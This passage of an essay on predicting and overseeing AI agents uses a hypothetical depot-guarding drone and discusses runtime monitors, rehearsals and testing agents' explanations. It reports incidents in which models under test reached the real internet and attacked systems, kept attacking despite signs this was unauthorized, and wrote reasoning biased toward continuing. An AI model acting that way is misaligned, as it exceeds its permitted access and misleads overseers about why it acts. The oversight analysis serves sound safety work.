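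*LUDIUS* (2026), which tests models on simulated household robot tasks, provides some evidence that models use the instructions they receive instead of guessing from habit. In one part of the test, the researchers gave models a household's rules and then reversed them. Models passed under the reversed rules in 56 of the 57 cases they had passed under the original rules. This is strong evidence for cases in which a model could do the task, but it leaves out those it failed the first time.

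The other evidence also suggests that more capable models are more predictable on familiar work. The five best models in Kelly and colleagues' exam were far more consistent than the weakest of the 12 models in its main comparison, which scored 18.6 percent. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer and more consistent errors on easy questions. Opus 4.7 was also much less likely to continue its attack when Anthropic added signs that the attack was unauthorized.

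Greater capability seems to make an agent's results easier to predict on short, familiar tasks with clear instructions, but it helps much less on long tasks in unfamiliar circumstances. Overseers are also likely to give stronger agents longer and harder tasks, so they may encounter as many surprises as before, even if each new agent is more consistent on the old tasks.

### The commander's choice

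Rabanser and colleagues state the safety engineering principle that a system with expected failures is preferable to one with rare but unpredictable failures. Whether this holds at the depot depends on who besides the overseers can foresee the failures.

Suppose a simple drone stops every intruder on clear nights and none in fog, and one night in five is foggy. The commander posts human guards on foggy nights, and they stop 90 percent of intruders. A stronger drone stops 95 percent in any weather, but nobody can tell when it will fail. The commander can afford the same number of guard shifts for it and assigns them to random nights. If the guards are just as likely to catch the intruders that the strong drone misses, the shares stopped are:

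| Defense | Intruder picks a night at random | Intruder waits for fog |
|---|---|---|
| Simple drone, guards on foggy nights | 98% | 90% |
| Stronger drone, guards on random nights | 96% | 96% |

The simple drone is better against a thief who might come on any night, because the commander knows exactly when to send help, but the stronger drone is better against an enemy who has studied the depot and waits for fog. The stronger drone loses that advantage if the enemy finds a flaw in it, as attackers did with KataGo. The table counts only missed intruders. If the stronger drone's rare failures include attacking the goatherd, the commander should choose the simple one or keep the stronger one unarmed.

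#### What limits can restore

Runtime monitors and other enforced limits let the commander rule out some outcomes without predicting the agent's plan. These limits have to be built into the system, not just written in the instructions. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, and Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the tests had actually been cut off from the internet. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack, so the models had no written limit on their targets when the isolation failed.

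Shorter missions may also help, since agents make less consistent errors the longer they act. The runs in the four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A commander could have the depot agent report at set points and wait for approval before continuing, although an agent facing an intruder may not have time to wait.

#### Better rehearsals

The commander can run an agent many times in a simulator to see how its behavior varies. If it stops at the village road in 30 runs out of 30, the chance that it won't stop in those conditions is probably below 10 percent. Borrowing from Anthropic's restarts, the commander could also run the agent repeatedly from a critical moment in a recorded mission to see whether a good decision was typical or lucky.

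A rehearsal has to resemble the real task closely to predict how an agent will behave. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested models on designs for beams and disks, half of which broke a physical limit. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini rejected flawed designs when asked only whether a design was feasible, but accepted some when they had to produce a full answer. An agent that correctly identifies a goatherd in a picture quiz may therefore still chase him when it has to plan a patrol.

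Planning the same task several times can also reduce inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues averaged a model's answers to science questions and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They warn that this is usually impractical once an agent is acting, because nobody can undo its steps and start again. But the depot agent could draft ten patrol plans before takeoff, and a person could review the mission if the plans differed on something important, such as whether to cross the road.

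#### How far to trust an explanation

In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks largely to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, because the models kept writing this in their reasoning. By September, after further investigation, it had concluded that this reasoning was biased toward continuing the task and that its July claims about what the models believed were too strong.

The investigators reached this conclusion partly by editing the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet. The model then acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. If its stated belief had been the real reason for the attack, the weaker evidence should have had more effect.

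A commander can test an agent's explanation in the same way. If the depot agent reports that it chased the goatherd because he was carrying wire cutters, the testers can remove the wire cutters from the recorded images and run the agent again. If it still chases him, the explanation was wrong or incomplete, and the commander shouldn't use it to predict what the agent will do the next time the goatherd comes to fetch the goat.
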